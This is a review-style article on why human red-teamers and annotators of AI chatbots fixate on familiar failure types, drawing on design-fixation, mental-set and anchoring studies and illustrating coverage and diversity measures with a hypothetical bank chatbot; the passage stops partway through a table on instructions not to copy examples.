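# Fixation on Known Failure Types among Human Red-Teamers and Annotators

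## What fixation means in the search for AI failures

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail so that its developer can record and fix the failure. The name comes from security testing, where a "red team" plays the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, and adds that AI red teams often look for inputs that bring out undesirable behaviour. For a chatbot, an input is usually a typed request or a whole conversation.

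*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 relied on people. But *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a critique of how researchers compare red-teaming results, still describes manual red-teaming as critical for finding new vulnerabilities. A human team that keeps finding old ones is therefore failing at its purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists undetected vulnerabilities among the known problems of red-teaming. Fixation on familiar failures is one possible reason teams miss them.

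### Red-teamers and annotators

A red-teamer attacks an AI system. An annotator is paid to label data or write examples for a dataset, and in red-teaming usually reads the finished conversation and judges whether the system failed. The same people often do both jobs. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a trial of a red-teaming method at Google DeepMind, 225 of the 313 participants attacked a chatbot and 286 judged conversations, so at least 198 did both.

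Annotators also work outside red-teaming. Developers adjust language models to fit human annotators' preferences, and some annotators write the questions used to test later models.

Fixation can do damage both when red-teamers try to provoke failures and when annotators label them. A red-teamer may try only the attacks that worked last week, and someone writing test questions may produce fifty versions of one idea. An annotator who has learned to look for insults may miss a conversation in which the chatbot politely gave dangerous advice, so a failure that a red-teamer provoked goes unrecorded.

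### A hundred reports, three failure types

Suppose a bank asks ten people to red-team its customer-service chatbot, and each files ten reports. The chatbot insults a customer in 80 of the reports, misstates a fee in 15, and gives away another customer's address in 5. These are only three types of failure, but a manager who scrolls through the spreadsheet sees a hundred problems because each report has its own wording and transcript.

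The bank has found a hundred failing inputs but only three failure types, which are classes of failures that share a harm or a cause. Suppose the chatbot has twelve failure types in all, and the nine still undiscovered include promising loans that the bank never approved and giving worse answers to customers who write in Polish. Finding another eighty insults would not help the bank discover either one.

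The usual headline figure, attack success rate, does not show how many failure types the reports cover. It is the share of attempts that produce a failure. If the team needed 200 attempts to get its 100 reports, the rate is 50 percent, and it would still be 50 percent if the reports had covered all twelve types.

The bank needs to know the search's coverage, which is the share of existing failure types found at least once. Here it is 3 out of 12, or 25 percent. Red-teamers tend to use the word more loosely. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe coverage as a comprehensive view of a system's entire "harm surface" and regard it as the main objective of existing practice. Nobody knows how many failure types a real chatbot has, so red-teamers can count the types they find but cannot calculate coverage in the stricter sense. Only a researcher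 who planted the faults, or who has a complete list from another source, can do that.

Weidinger and colleagues point out that running more attacks costs more but doesn't guarantee wider coverage, because many attackers may exploit the same weakness.

### Fixation and anchoring

Fixation occurs when an example or solution people already know narrows what they produce or look for. The idea comes from research on designers. Jansson and Smith, who ran the first design-fixation experiment in 1991, called it "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts". Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso (2017) proposed a wider definition in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, a report on a workshop of researchers in the field. They define fixation as an unconscious bias that leads a designer to explore only some of the possible designs. The bias may come from experience,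 knowledge or assumptions as well as from an example.

Their definition carries over to red-teaming easily enough, with failure types in place of designs. The word "unconscious" is harder to apply, because a spreadsheet of reports doesn't show what the red-teamers were aware of, so it is easier to test for a cause than for a lack of awareness.

Anchoring is a narrower effect, on single judgments. A first value, label or case pulls later judgments towards it, and people adjust too little. In the classic demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of numbers spin and then estimated an unrelated percentage. The median estimate was 45 percent when the wheel stopped at 65 and 25 percent when it stopped at 10.

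In annotation, the anchor is often a label. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports anchoring among crowdworkers who saw labels suggested by a language model. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) describes annotators who stick to their first judgment despite contrary evidence. Separately, it describes annotators who become more likely to choose a label because they used it recently. Anchoring may make an annotator misjudge the case on the screen, but a fixated red-teamer may never try the cases that matter, even if they judge every case they do try correctly.

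### Other reasons why reports cluster

Fixation could explain the bank's 80 insults, but three other causes would produce the same spreadsheet.

**The red-teamers may be repeating what works, for good reasons.** If the bank pays per failure and insults are easy to provoke, it is sensible to keep provoking them. Red-teamers may also be assigned to repeat an attack, because a developer who has just repaired a fault needs people to attack it again. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso similarly say that searching a narrow area deeply can save designers time and sometimes lead them to more original ideas once they have used up the obvious ones. They warn that observers may mistake this persistence for fixation.

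**Red-teamers may lack the skill to find other kinds of failure.** Someone who can't read Polish won't discover that a chatbot's answers are worse in Polish, however open-mindedly they search. Weidinger and colleagues note that attacks often reflect the attackers' limited experience, and that most red-teaming has taken place in English.

**Red-teamers may find a narrow range of failures because the organisers asked only for those.** Kennedy and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise, run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which 457 people enrolled to attack three language models in three set scenarios. They were to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, errors or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide. A dataset from that exercise would cluster around those three themes however imaginative the participants were.

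Instructions to red-teamers vary widely in how specific they are. Feffer and colleagues found some that named a single risk area and its subcategories, and others as open as "make the AI behave badly", a phrase they quote from the exercise behind Anthropic's 2022 dataset. They conclude that the design of an exercise largely determines which harms it covers, and that it cannot rule out harms participants were not told to look for. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), current practice favours risks that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy.

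*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on what annotators contribute when developers train models on human preferences, observes that some annotators extend the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. These annotators should follow the designers' examples closely. Doing so would be a fault in someone whose task is to think of cases the designers missed.

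These explanations can also be true together, and published accounts do not always distinguish them. Weidinger and colleagues write that red-teamers may gravitate towards "familiar or easily exploitable vulnerabilities". That is plausible, but familiarity and ease are different causes. The bank should change what its red-teamers see before they start if the problem is familiarity, and what it pays for if the problem is ease.

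### What a comparison group adds

The 80 insults alone can't show which explanation is right, because each explanation predicts them. The explanations predict different numbers under other conditions, so the bank needs a second group to tell which is right.

Suppose the bank recruits forty new people and randomly splits them into two halves with the same instructions, pay and time. One half also sees a sample report in which the chatbot insults a customer. Random assignment makes the halves roughly equal in skill. If insults make up 80 percent of the reports from people who saw the sample and 78 percent from people who did not, the sample made little or no difference, and the bank should look for another cause of the high share of insults. If the figures are 80 and 35 percent, and the gap is too large to be chance, the sample caused it.

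Researchers use the term "conformity to examples" for how much more often features of a shown example appear in the work of people who saw it than in the work of people who saw no example. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso explain that the method supports a causal claim because the experimenter controls what participants have just learned.

Such a comparison may not show whether people copied the sample report unintentionally. A sample report narrows attention, but conscientious workers may also take it as a hint about what the organiser wants and copy it on purpose. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso concede that design experiments often do not check whether repetition was unintentional. The gap in the bank's coverage is the same either way, but the remedy may differ. An instruction to look elsewhere should be enough for people who copied deliberately, but may not be enough for people who did not know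 they were copying.

The other limit is that experimenters can randomly assign examples to participants, but not years of experience. A security specialist who has spent ten years on one kind of attack may be more fixated than a novice could become from reading any sample report. Comparisons of experts with novices are therefore weaker evidence about cause, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

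Outside the laboratory, there is usually no comparison. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso retell a story about Rolls-Royce engineers who kept the shape of steam-turbine blades when developing blades for gas turbines, and so were slow to adopt better materials. They class it as an anecdote because it came with no data and no description of how any data were collected.

### Measuring breadth

A comparison also needs a number to compare. The simplest is a count of the failure types found. Another is the share of all reports that falls in the three commonest types, which shows how top-heavy the search was. The effective number of types takes in the whole distribution:

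effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of reports of a given type, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means the sum over all types. The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain the type of a randomly drawn report is. The exponential converts that uncertainty into a number of types.

For the bank's team the shares are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05:

- insults: 0.80 × ln 0.80 = −0.1785
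- wrong fees: 0.15 × ln 0.15 = −0.2846
- leaked addresses: 0.05 × ln 0.05 = −0.1498

The three products add up to −0.6129. Reversing the sign and taking the exponential gives exp(0.6129), or about 1.85, so the team's reports are as varied as if they were spread evenly across slightly fewer than two types.

The effective number matches most people's sense of diversity better than entropy does. In *Entropy and diversity*, the ecologist Jost (2006) compares a community of eight equally common species with one of sixteen. Most people would call the second community twice as diverse. The effective number doubles from 8 to 16, while the entropy, in base-two logarithms, rises only from 3.0 to 4.0.

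The measures can disagree, as they do for these three imaginary teams that each file 100 reports on the bank's chatbot:

| Team | Reports per failure type | Types found | Share of top three | Effective number | Coverage (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the bank's team) | 80, 15, 5 | 3 | 100% | 1.85 | 25% |
| B | 94, then six types with 1 each | 7 | 96% | 1.40 | 58% |
| C | ten types with 10 each | 10 | 30% | 10 | 83% |

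Team C did best on every measure. Whether A or B did better depends on the question. For a bank that wants to know what is wrong with its chatbot, B did better, because it found more than twice as many failure types as A, and one good report may be all an engineer needs to start a repair. But B put nearly all its effort into one type, and its effective number is lower than A's. The effective number is the better guide to where people spent their attention, which is closer to what fixation means. A study that reports only the number of types or only the effective number leaves out something important. So does a study that compares a team with 100 reports to a team with 1,000, because a longer search tends to find more types whatever the searchers' habits.

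All of these figures depend on how someone divided the failures into types. Suppose an analyst at the bank splits each of team A's three types into failures with new customers and failures with existing ones, and the reports divide evenly between the two. The team now has six types, and its effective number has risen from 1.85 to 3.69, though nobody has found anything new. Jost considers this doubling a virtue, and it is one for species, because biologists have reasonably firm grounds for telling them apart, but there are no such grounds for failure types. Kennedy and colleagues report complaints that developers' own categories leave little room for those that users might name, and that popular lists of harms are too general for most exercises. Some ecologists weight species by how different they are, so that near-duplicates add little to the total, but somebody must still decide which failures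 are alike. The safest comparisons apply one list, fixed in advance, to every group in the same study.

### Four proposed remedies

Red-teaming organisers already act on beliefs about what broadens a search. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, a public guide for developers, recommends a version of each of the four remedies that researchers have tested.

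One remedy is to change the instructions. Microsoft's guide advises starting with open-ended testing, in which people record any problem they find, then moving on to guided testing against a list of harms. A more controlled version is the parameterised instruction, a template with slots (the rule to break, the topic, the group to target) that the organiser fills in for each attempt. Another remedy is to supply examples, which the guide suggests including in the list of harms. It also recommends having ordinary users and subject specialists work alongside security testers. The last remedy is rotation, moving people from one assigned area to another on a schedule. Microsoft suggests considering a switch between rounds to bring fresh perspectives to each harm and "maintain creativity", but warns that people need time to learn the instructions for a new area.

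The guide cites no experiments to support this advice, and part of it could backfire. Microsoft proposes a shared spreadsheet where red-teamers can read each other's examples to avoid duplicates and get ideas. A red-teamer who reads that spreadsheet before starting work is in much the same position as the people who saw the bank's sample report.

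## Theories of why people return to failures they know

Suppose a red-teamer at the bank opens the shared spreadsheet, reads ten reports of insults, and then files ten more. Reading the reports may have made other failures harder to remember, or drawn attention away from them. The red-teamer may have started from a colleague's report and changed it too little, or may have worked out that insults are the quickest way to earn money. The spreadsheet may also have had no effect, and the red-teamer would have reported insults anyway. The bank needs to know which explanation is right, because a bonus for new failure types won't help someone who can't think of any.

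### One memory leads to its neighbours

Thinking of ways to make a chatbot fail is largely a search of memory. Nijstad and Stroebe's *How the group affects the mind* (2006) models this kind of search as two repeating stages, in a model called SIAM (search for ideas in associative memory). A person activates some knowledge related to the problem, then uses it to produce ideas. A red-teamer who begins by remembering a rude chatbot activates knowledge about rudeness, so the next ideas are likely to involve sarcasm or swearing. Those ideas activate more of the same knowledge, until the red-teamer can't think of anything new and either tries another starting point or gives up.

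Association explains why ideas come in runs, but not why other ideas should become harder to reach. Evidence that they do comes from research on part-list cueing, in which people study a list of words and some of them then receive part of the list as hints. When Slamecka gave people half of the words in 1968, they recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who had no hints. Bjork, Bjork and Caughey (2007) contrast such results with the idea, which goes back to Aristotle, that each item recalled helps to bring back the next. *Deceitful Hints* (Pepe, Moyer and colleagues, 2023) combined 109 samples, totaling 5,605 participants, and found a robust, medium-sized impairment. As few as four hints have produced it.

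Psychologists disagree about why hints impair recall. *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (2018) reviews three accounts. The hinted words may become so prominent that they come to mind in place of the others, people may suppress the other words while they read the hints, or the hints may disrupt the order in which people had planned to recall the list. If the hints only disrupt a plan, recall should recover once the experimenter removes them. It does recover when people have learned the list thoroughly, but one experiment found that the impairment persisted when they had studied it only once. So the bank couldn't count on closing the spreadsheet to undo its effect.

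Findings from word lists may not apply to red-teaming, because red-teamers draw on general knowledge, where the results are mixed. Pepe and colleagues cite one study in which naming some US states did not impair recall of the rest, and another in which it did. They also cite a study that found impairment only when the hints came from the same category as the items people were trying to recall. If red-teamers' memories are organised by failure type, reading about some insults might make other insults harder to think of without affecting how easily wrong fees come to mind. Hints can also improve recall, as they did in an experiment that tested people 48 hours after studying instead of a few minutes after.

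If memory is the obstacle, red-teamers know about other kinds of failure but can't bring them to mind. Naming a neglected area, with a prompt such as "think about fees", should then produce new kinds of report at once, without training or extra pay, just as people recall more of a categorised list when they have the category names.

### A method that works hides a better one

A familiar solution can also keep people from noticing available alternatives. Psychologists call this mental set, or the Einstellung effect. In the classic demonstration, a 1942 experiment, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water using three imaginary jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes a problem with jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21 units, then pour off 3 units twice.

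*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes how Luchins gave people several problems that the same long method could solve. He then asked them to measure 20 units using jars that held 23, 49 and 3. The long method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but 23 − 3 is much easier. Many people used the long method anyway. When he next gave them a problem that only a short method could solve, many said it was impossible. A control group that had not been given the earlier problems solved it quickly.

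Luchins thought that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this by randomly assigning 81 undergraduates to solve between 0 and 40 practice problems before the critical ones:

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both problems where either method worked | Solved the problem that required the short method |
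|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

The percentages imply groups of only 9 to 21 students, so no single figure deserves much weight. But the two columns fall after different amounts of practice. One practice problem was enough to stop most students from using the short method when the long one still worked. When the long method failed, nearly everyone found the short one unless they had practised at least 20 times.

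Chess experts trying to find the quickest win are less likely to ignore a shorter solution they have noticed, which the students who used the long method may have done. Bilalić and colleagues showed strong players a position that White could win in five moves, by a sequence every good player knows, or in three moves by a less familiar route. Half of the International Masters, 18 percent of the Masters and none of the lower-ranked Candidate Masters found the three-move win. When the players who missed it saw almost the same board, with one bishop moved so that the five-move win no longer worked, all of them found the three-move win.

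To measure how much the familiar win had hindered the stronger players, the researchers gave the second board to weaker players who had not seen the first. The success rates were 63 percent for Class A players, 13 percent for Class B and zero for Class C. Each rate is close to that of players three standard deviations stronger who were distracted by the familiar win. In a game, a player that much weaker has almost no chance of beating the stronger one.

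The researchers then tracked the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters as they studied one board or the other. According to Bilalić and McLeod, only five players saw the board with two solutions. All five said they were looking for something shorter than the five-move win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in that win, and none of them found the alternative. When the experimenters told them what they had missed, one protested, "I would have noticed such a simple solution." Everyone who saw the other board found the shorter solution.

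Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the first idea directs attention to whatever fits it, which makes the idea look better and the alternatives harder to notice. The effect also continued after its cause was gone. Players who had already struggled with the first board took 78 seconds on average to solve the second, while equally skilled players who had not seen the first board took 37.

People are less likely to stick with a familiar idea when it is plainly bad. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 novices. In a position where the familiar move was good but not the best, 8 of the 17 players in each group chose it. In three positions where it was a blunder, no expert chose it and most novices avoided it. Only one position had a good familiar move, but the comparison agrees with the water-jar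 results. Red-teaming seems closer to that position, because an insult is a genuine failure that the bank wants to know about, so finding another one gives the red-teamer no reason to look elsewhere.

If mental set is the cause, people who have provoked forty insults from a model should search more narrowly than people who have only read forty reports of such insults. The first group should also keep producing variations on insults even when they are paid to find something else and are sincerely trying to.

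### Starting from an example and changing it too little

Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring with arithmetic as well as with a wheel of numbers. They gave students five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written from 1 up to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Students had time for only the first few multiplications, so those who began with the large numbers started from a higher figure, and both groups adjusted too little.

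A red-teamer might anchor on a sample report by taking the conversation in it, changing the topic or the customer, and stopping once the result seems different enough. This is only analogous to numerical anchoring, because failure types don't lie along a scale. Anchoring applies more directly to annotators who rate severity. If they rate the first conversation of the day nine out of ten, their next few ratings may be too high.

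Anchoring can occur without practice or past success. If two people who have never made a chatbot fail start from different samples, each should therefore write reports that resemble their own sample. This should happen even if they are told that the samples were chosen at random, and the resemblance should be stronger when they are in a hurry.

### Repeating a known failure may simply pay

Someone who has thought of other failures may still have good reason not to pursue them. In *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn how well each strategy performs and choose the one that best balances benefits against time and effort.

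The bank's red-teamers could earn far more by repeating a known failure than by searching for new types. Suppose the bank pays $2 per failure. A familiar way of provoking insults takes five minutes and works 80 percent of the time, so 12 attempts in an hour yield an average of 9.6 failures, worth $19.20. An attempt to find a new type takes twenty minutes and works 10 percent of the time, so an hour yields an average of 0.3 failures, worth 60 cents. The bank would have to pay $64 for each new type to make searching as profitable as repeating insults. AI attackers trained to maximise successes can narrow their attacks for a similar reason.

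Some of what looks like mental set may be an attempt to save mental effort. A student who keeps using the long method, for example, avoids the work of looking for a shorter one. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, attributes rigid thinking to people avoiding two kinds of effort, keeping the details of a task in mind and switching from one way of representing the task to another. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso likewise ask whether design fixation is a way of coping when there is too much to think about. But saving effort is a poor explanation for the people who declared a solvable problem impossible, since their method had stopped working. It also doesn't fit the chess players who went on searching and still missed the answer.

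Red-teamers who repeat themselves for the money should be able to list the failure types they are neglecting if asked. Their reports should also change as soon as they are paid only for new types, even if everyone has read the same spreadsheet. People with a memory block or a mental set should find it harder to switch to new types.

### The examples may be what people would have produced anyway

Organisers tend to choose typical failures as examples, and typical failures are the ones people think of first. So someone who reports insults after seeing a sample insult may have thought of them without the sample.

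Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, tried to separate this explanation from copying. They gave sixteen mechanical engineering students twenty minutes to invent devices for watering house plants during a holiday. Eight students saw four example designs and were told not to replicate them as they stood, and the other eight saw none. The researchers then broke each idea into parts, such as where the water is stored and what regulates its flow, and sorted the solutions for each part into categories.

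Students who saw examples and students who did not drew on the categories in the examples at similar rates. They also covered almost the same number of categories in total, on average 12.9 with examples and 13.0 without. But the students who saw examples had not already seen only 6.0 of their categories there, whereas all 13.0 were new for the others. Perttula and Liikkanen conclude that the examples had already covered obvious solutions that the students would otherwise have thought of themselves.

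That difference depends on how the researchers counted. Students who saw the examples got no credit for solutions that appeared in them. The control students had also come up with such solutions, but their score for new categories equals their total, so the researchers deducted nothing from it. The students who saw the examples did not explore less widely. Similarly, a bank that counts only failures missing from its sample reports should apply that rule even to people who never saw the samples.

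With eight students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate amount of copying, and the instruction not to replicate the examples may have reduced it. The students also saw four varied designs, whereas earlier design experiments, which found copying, typically showed one. The examples were of some use, since in thirteen cases a student referred to one just before producing a new kind of solution.

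An unusual example would make a clearer test. Suppose almost nobody reports unapproved loans without prompting, and the bank shows half its red-teamers a sample report about one. If people only report what they would have reported anyway, reports of unapproved loans should stay rare in both groups. A jump among those who saw the sample would mean the sample had changed what they looked for.

### How much a narrow search misses

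All five explanations leave the bank with an uneven search, and a simple model shows what the unevenness costs. Suppose each attempt finds exactly one failure, and the probability that it belongs to type *i* is p_i. The chance that a single attempt misses type *i* is 1 − p_i. If attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is (1 − p_i)^n, so the chance of finding it at least once is one minus that. Adding up these chances over all types gives the expected number found:

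expected types found = Σ[1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

If a chatbot has 20 failure types and the search is even, each attempt has a 0.05 probability of finding a given type. The probability of missing that type in 100 attempts is 0.95^100, or about 0.0059, so the expected number of types found is 20 × (1 − 0.0059), or about 19.88.

Now suppose three familiar types take up 85 percent of attempts in equal shares, and the other 17 types split the rest equally. Each familiar type has a probability of 0.2833 per attempt, so 100 attempts are practically certain to find all three. Each of the others has a probability of 0.15 / 17, or 0.00882. The chance of missing any given one of them is 0.99118^100, or 0.412, so the search should find 17 × 0.588, or 9.99, of them, for a total of 12.99 types.

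| Attempts | Even search | Search with three favourites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.03 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 19.88 | 12.99 |
| 300 | 20.00 | 18.81 |
| 560 | 20.00 | 19.88 |

The uneven search needs about 560 attempts to match what the even one finds in 100. Extra effort does eventually make up for a narrow search, but here 85 percent of the attempts repeat three failures the bank already knows about.

The model probably overestimates the range of failures that real red-teamers find. It treats attempts as independent, but if one idea cues the next, a person who has just provoked an insult is more likely than usual to try for another. It also gives every failure type some chance of being found, but someone who can't read Polish has no chance of finding failures in Polish, however many attempts they make.

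### Shared favourites and different favourites

Organisers usually employ several red-teamers, and one person's blind spot may be another's favourite. The formula extends to a group if each member *j* has their own probabilities p_ij and makes n_j attempts. A group misses a type only if every member misses it, so the chances of missing it multiply:

expected types found = Σ_i [1 − Π_j (1 − p_ij)^(n_j)]

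Here Π_j means the product over all members. Suppose 20 people make five attempts each on the same chatbot, and each devotes 85 percent of their attempts to three favourite types. On average each person finds 3.2 types, compared with 4.5 for someone who searches evenly. The group's result depends on how the favourites overlap:

| Favourites within the group | Expected types found (of 20) |
|---|---|
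| All 20 people share the same three | 12.99 |
| Two camps of ten, with no favourites in common | 14.23 |
| Five camps of four, with no favourites in common | 17.93 |
| Each person has three favourites drawn at random | 19.37 |
| Each type is a favourite of exactly three people | 19.94 |

Every person in every row is equally fixated. When favourites are spread evenly across the types, the group finds slightly more than the 19.88 expected from 20 people with no favourites, because the result depends less on chance when people specialise. Two camps, perhaps security testers and content moderators, do only a little better than one. A bank with a limited budget may therefore gain more from recruiting people with different habits than from trying to change each person's habits.

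That advantage may shrink once members see each other's work. In a study described in The Psychologist, the psychologists Kohn and Smith asked students to spend twenty minutes listing ways to improve their university. Some could read three other people's ideas in a chat window, while others worked alone and had their lists combined afterwards. The combined lists contained more ideas and covered more categories than the chat groups' lists. Memory experiments also find that people who recall a list together remember less than the same number of people who recall it separately and have their answers pooled.

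Shared fixation is only one possible reason a talking group might be less productive. Nijstad and Stroebe show that waiting for a turn to speak interferes with both stages of their model, which could reduce a group's output even if nobody's thinking had narrowed. They also argue that other people's ideas can help by activating relevant knowledge. *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective*, which is based partly on computer simulations of associative memory, recommends trying to keep that benefit by exchanging ideas in writing, alternating solitary and group work, and mixing different kinds of people.

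## Laboratory experiments on designers who are shown an example

Design researchers have run the bank's comparison many times, asking participants to design new products instead of finding chatbot failures. Some participants see a picture of an existing solution before they start, while others read only the problem. The researchers then compare what the two groups draw. Sessions typically last thirty or sixty minutes.

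### The first experiments and their replications

Jansson and Smith's student designers worked alone. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso list the students' three design problems: a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people, and a disposable coffee cup that wouldn't spill. Some students also saw a picture of a solution.

The pictured solutions had serious faults. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) reused the tasks in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* and described what was wrong with each example. The measuring cup could measure only in fixed steps, though the brief asked for any quantity. The coffee cup leaked if it lay on its side with the mouthpiece turned halfway. The rack made it hard to load a bicycle in the middle. These faults matter because designers have no good reason to copy them, as they might with a feature that works.

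Students who had seen a picture of an example design used its features more often than students who had not, and they copied faulty features too. According to Perttula and Liikkanen, Jansson and Smith also found the effect in experienced designers. The examples did not reduce the number of designs, so counting designs would not have revealed the effect.

Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993) report in *Fixation Effects* that attempts to replicate the result had largely failed, and that the apparent fixation in some of them was closely related to how well people already knew existing products. They therefore chose one of the original problems for which familiarity was less of a concern. They recruited designers with the same training and experience as the original participants, added designers from other disciplines, and made a second example picture. The effect was clear when designers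 from the original discipline saw the original picture, but it did not appear with the new picture or among designers from other disciplines.

Purcell and Gero (1996), in *Design and other types of fixation*, reviewed this series of experiments, in which mechanical engineers fixated on the examples and industrial designers did not. They suggested that people are more likely to fixate on an example when it uses principles from their own field. Viswanathan and Linsey (2011), in *Understanding Fixation*, offer another explanation, that industrial designers learn to look beyond any single field. Showing industrial designers an example based on principles they know well could help decide between the two, because only the first explanation predicts that they would fixate on it.

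Perttula and Liikkanen cite one earlier experiment in which people copied most when the examples contained common ideas. If the same holds for red-teaming, a sample report about leaked data might narrow the search of a security tester, who probably thinks of leaks already, but not that of a content moderator.

### Fewer categories but more novel ideas

*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies. People who saw examples had more ideas related to those examples, and their ideas fell into fewer categories. But their ideas were also more novel, and solutions that copied more from the examples tended to be of higher quality.

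A narrower search can produce more novel ideas because the two measures use different comparisons. The number of categories describes how widely one person searched, while novelty describes how unusual each idea is. Suppose that red-teamers who see no sample report file 60 percent of their reports about insults, 30 percent about wrong fees, 5 percent about unapproved loans and 5 percent about worse answers in Polish. One way to score a report's novelty is to subtract the share of its type from 1. An insult then scores 0.40, a wrong fee 0.70 and a loan 0.95. Three imaginary red-teamers file eight reports each:

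| Sample report | Reports filed | Types found | Average novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 insults, 3 wrong fees, 1 loan | 3 | 0.58 |
| An unapproved loan | 7 loans, 1 insult | 2 | 0.88 |
| An insult | 7 insults, 1 wrong fee | 2 | 0.44 |

Both samples narrowed the search, but the unusual one moved it to an area few people explore. Sio and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which novelty and quality improved more when people saw fewer and less common examples. They suggest that a single uncommon example may lead people to search one remote area deeply instead of moving between areas.

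This doesn't mean the bank should show everyone the loan report, because loans would soon be as familiar as insults, even though each new loan report would still score 0.95 against what people file unprompted. Perttula and Liikkanen suggest that if examples work by creating a mental set, showing two or more very different ones should make fixation easy to avoid. The bank might do that if it wants each person to search widely, or show one unusual sample if it wants a close look at a neglected area.

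The link between copying and quality also has more than one possible explanation. Copying may have improved the designs, or skilled designers may have been better at recognising which parts were worth copying.

In 2011, Agogué and colleagues compared two kinds of example. A restrictive example develops a product in a way that designers already know, and an expansive one adds something original. Howard and colleagues illustrate the difference with a shopping trolley. Giving it four wheels is restrictive, while adding a display panel that the supermarket doesn't provide is expansive. In the experiment, people who saw an expansive example had more original ideas than people who saw none, and those who saw a restrictive example had fewer and less creative ideas. Howard and colleagues could not tell whether routine variations on an expansive example counted as original. If they did, people could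 have raised their scores by copying.

Howard and colleagues believe their experiment supports the distinction, because teams copied many faults from the bicycle rack, the most restrictive of the three examples. But before any training, teams copied slightly more faults from the measuring cup (1.11 per design) than from the rack (1.00).

### When the example arrives

Examples may do less harm once people have used up their own first ideas. In another experiment that Perttula and Liikkanen describe, half the participants saw examples at the start and half saw them after twenty minutes. The early group covered fewer categories. The researchers again attribute this largely to how solutions were counted, since the late group could still get credit for the obvious ones.

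Howard had earlier tried the same delay at a packaging company, showing people ideas from similar projects after they had brainstormed for thirty minutes. The ideas helped them produce more suggestions, and more appropriate ones. Ideas from their own industry worked as well as ideas from elsewhere, which counts against the view that examples must be distant from the problem to be useful.

These results fit Microsoft's advice to begin red-teaming with open-ended testing and bring in a list of harms later. Neither experiment tested that advice, and a list of harms is less specific than a worked example.

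Designers can also get examples from AI image generators. In a 2024 experiment with 60 people, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues found that participants who used a generator fixated more on an initial example than a baseline group did, and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas. Image generators have improved a great deal since then, but better images may not prevent fixation. A generator draws what its user describes, so someone with only one idea may get back several attractive versions of it.

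### Telling people not to copy

An organiser who has to show a sample report could warn people not to copy it. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether such warnings work. Chrysikou and Weisberg found in 2005 that pointing out an example's flaws was not enough, but that telling people to avoid them reduced copying. Jansson and Smith had earlier found that participants kept copying even when told to avoid the example's features.

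In a 1993 study, Smith and colleagues asked people to invent toys and imaginary creatures. They showed one group examples, told them that the examples restricted creativity, and said their own ideas should be different. This group's ideas still resembled the examples as much as the ideas of people who saw them without a warning. A group encouraged to produce similar ideas copied more. The researchers concluded that people had conformed because they couldn't forget what they had seen.

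The wording of these instructions varied from study to study. In *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly therefore compared five levels of instruction in one experiment with 303 first-year engineering students at Cambridge. The students had ten minutes to think of ways people could avoid owning a series of ever-larger bicycles as they grow up. One group of 28 saw no example. The rest saw a drawing of an adjustable bicycle with either swappable (modular) or extending (telescopic) parts. The instruction beneath the drawing ranged from "make sure you do not use features from this example" to telling students to make sure they did use them.

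In this table, the first figure in each pair is for the modular bicycle and the second is for the telescopic one:

| Instruction about the example's features | Ideas per student | Ideas that were bicycles | Ideas with a physical feature of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example shown | 2.39 | 60% | 12% / 36% |
| Do not use them | 1.50 / 1.29 | 85% / 92% | 8% / 64% |
| Avoid using them | 1.30 / 1.56 | 89% / 85% | 21% / 38% |
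| No instruction | 1.48 / 1.44 | 90% / 86% | 11% / 36% |
| Consider using them | 1.41 / 1.38 | 95% / 84% | 44% / 64% |
| Make sure you use them | 1.54 / 1.62 | 84% / 88% | 57% / 62% |

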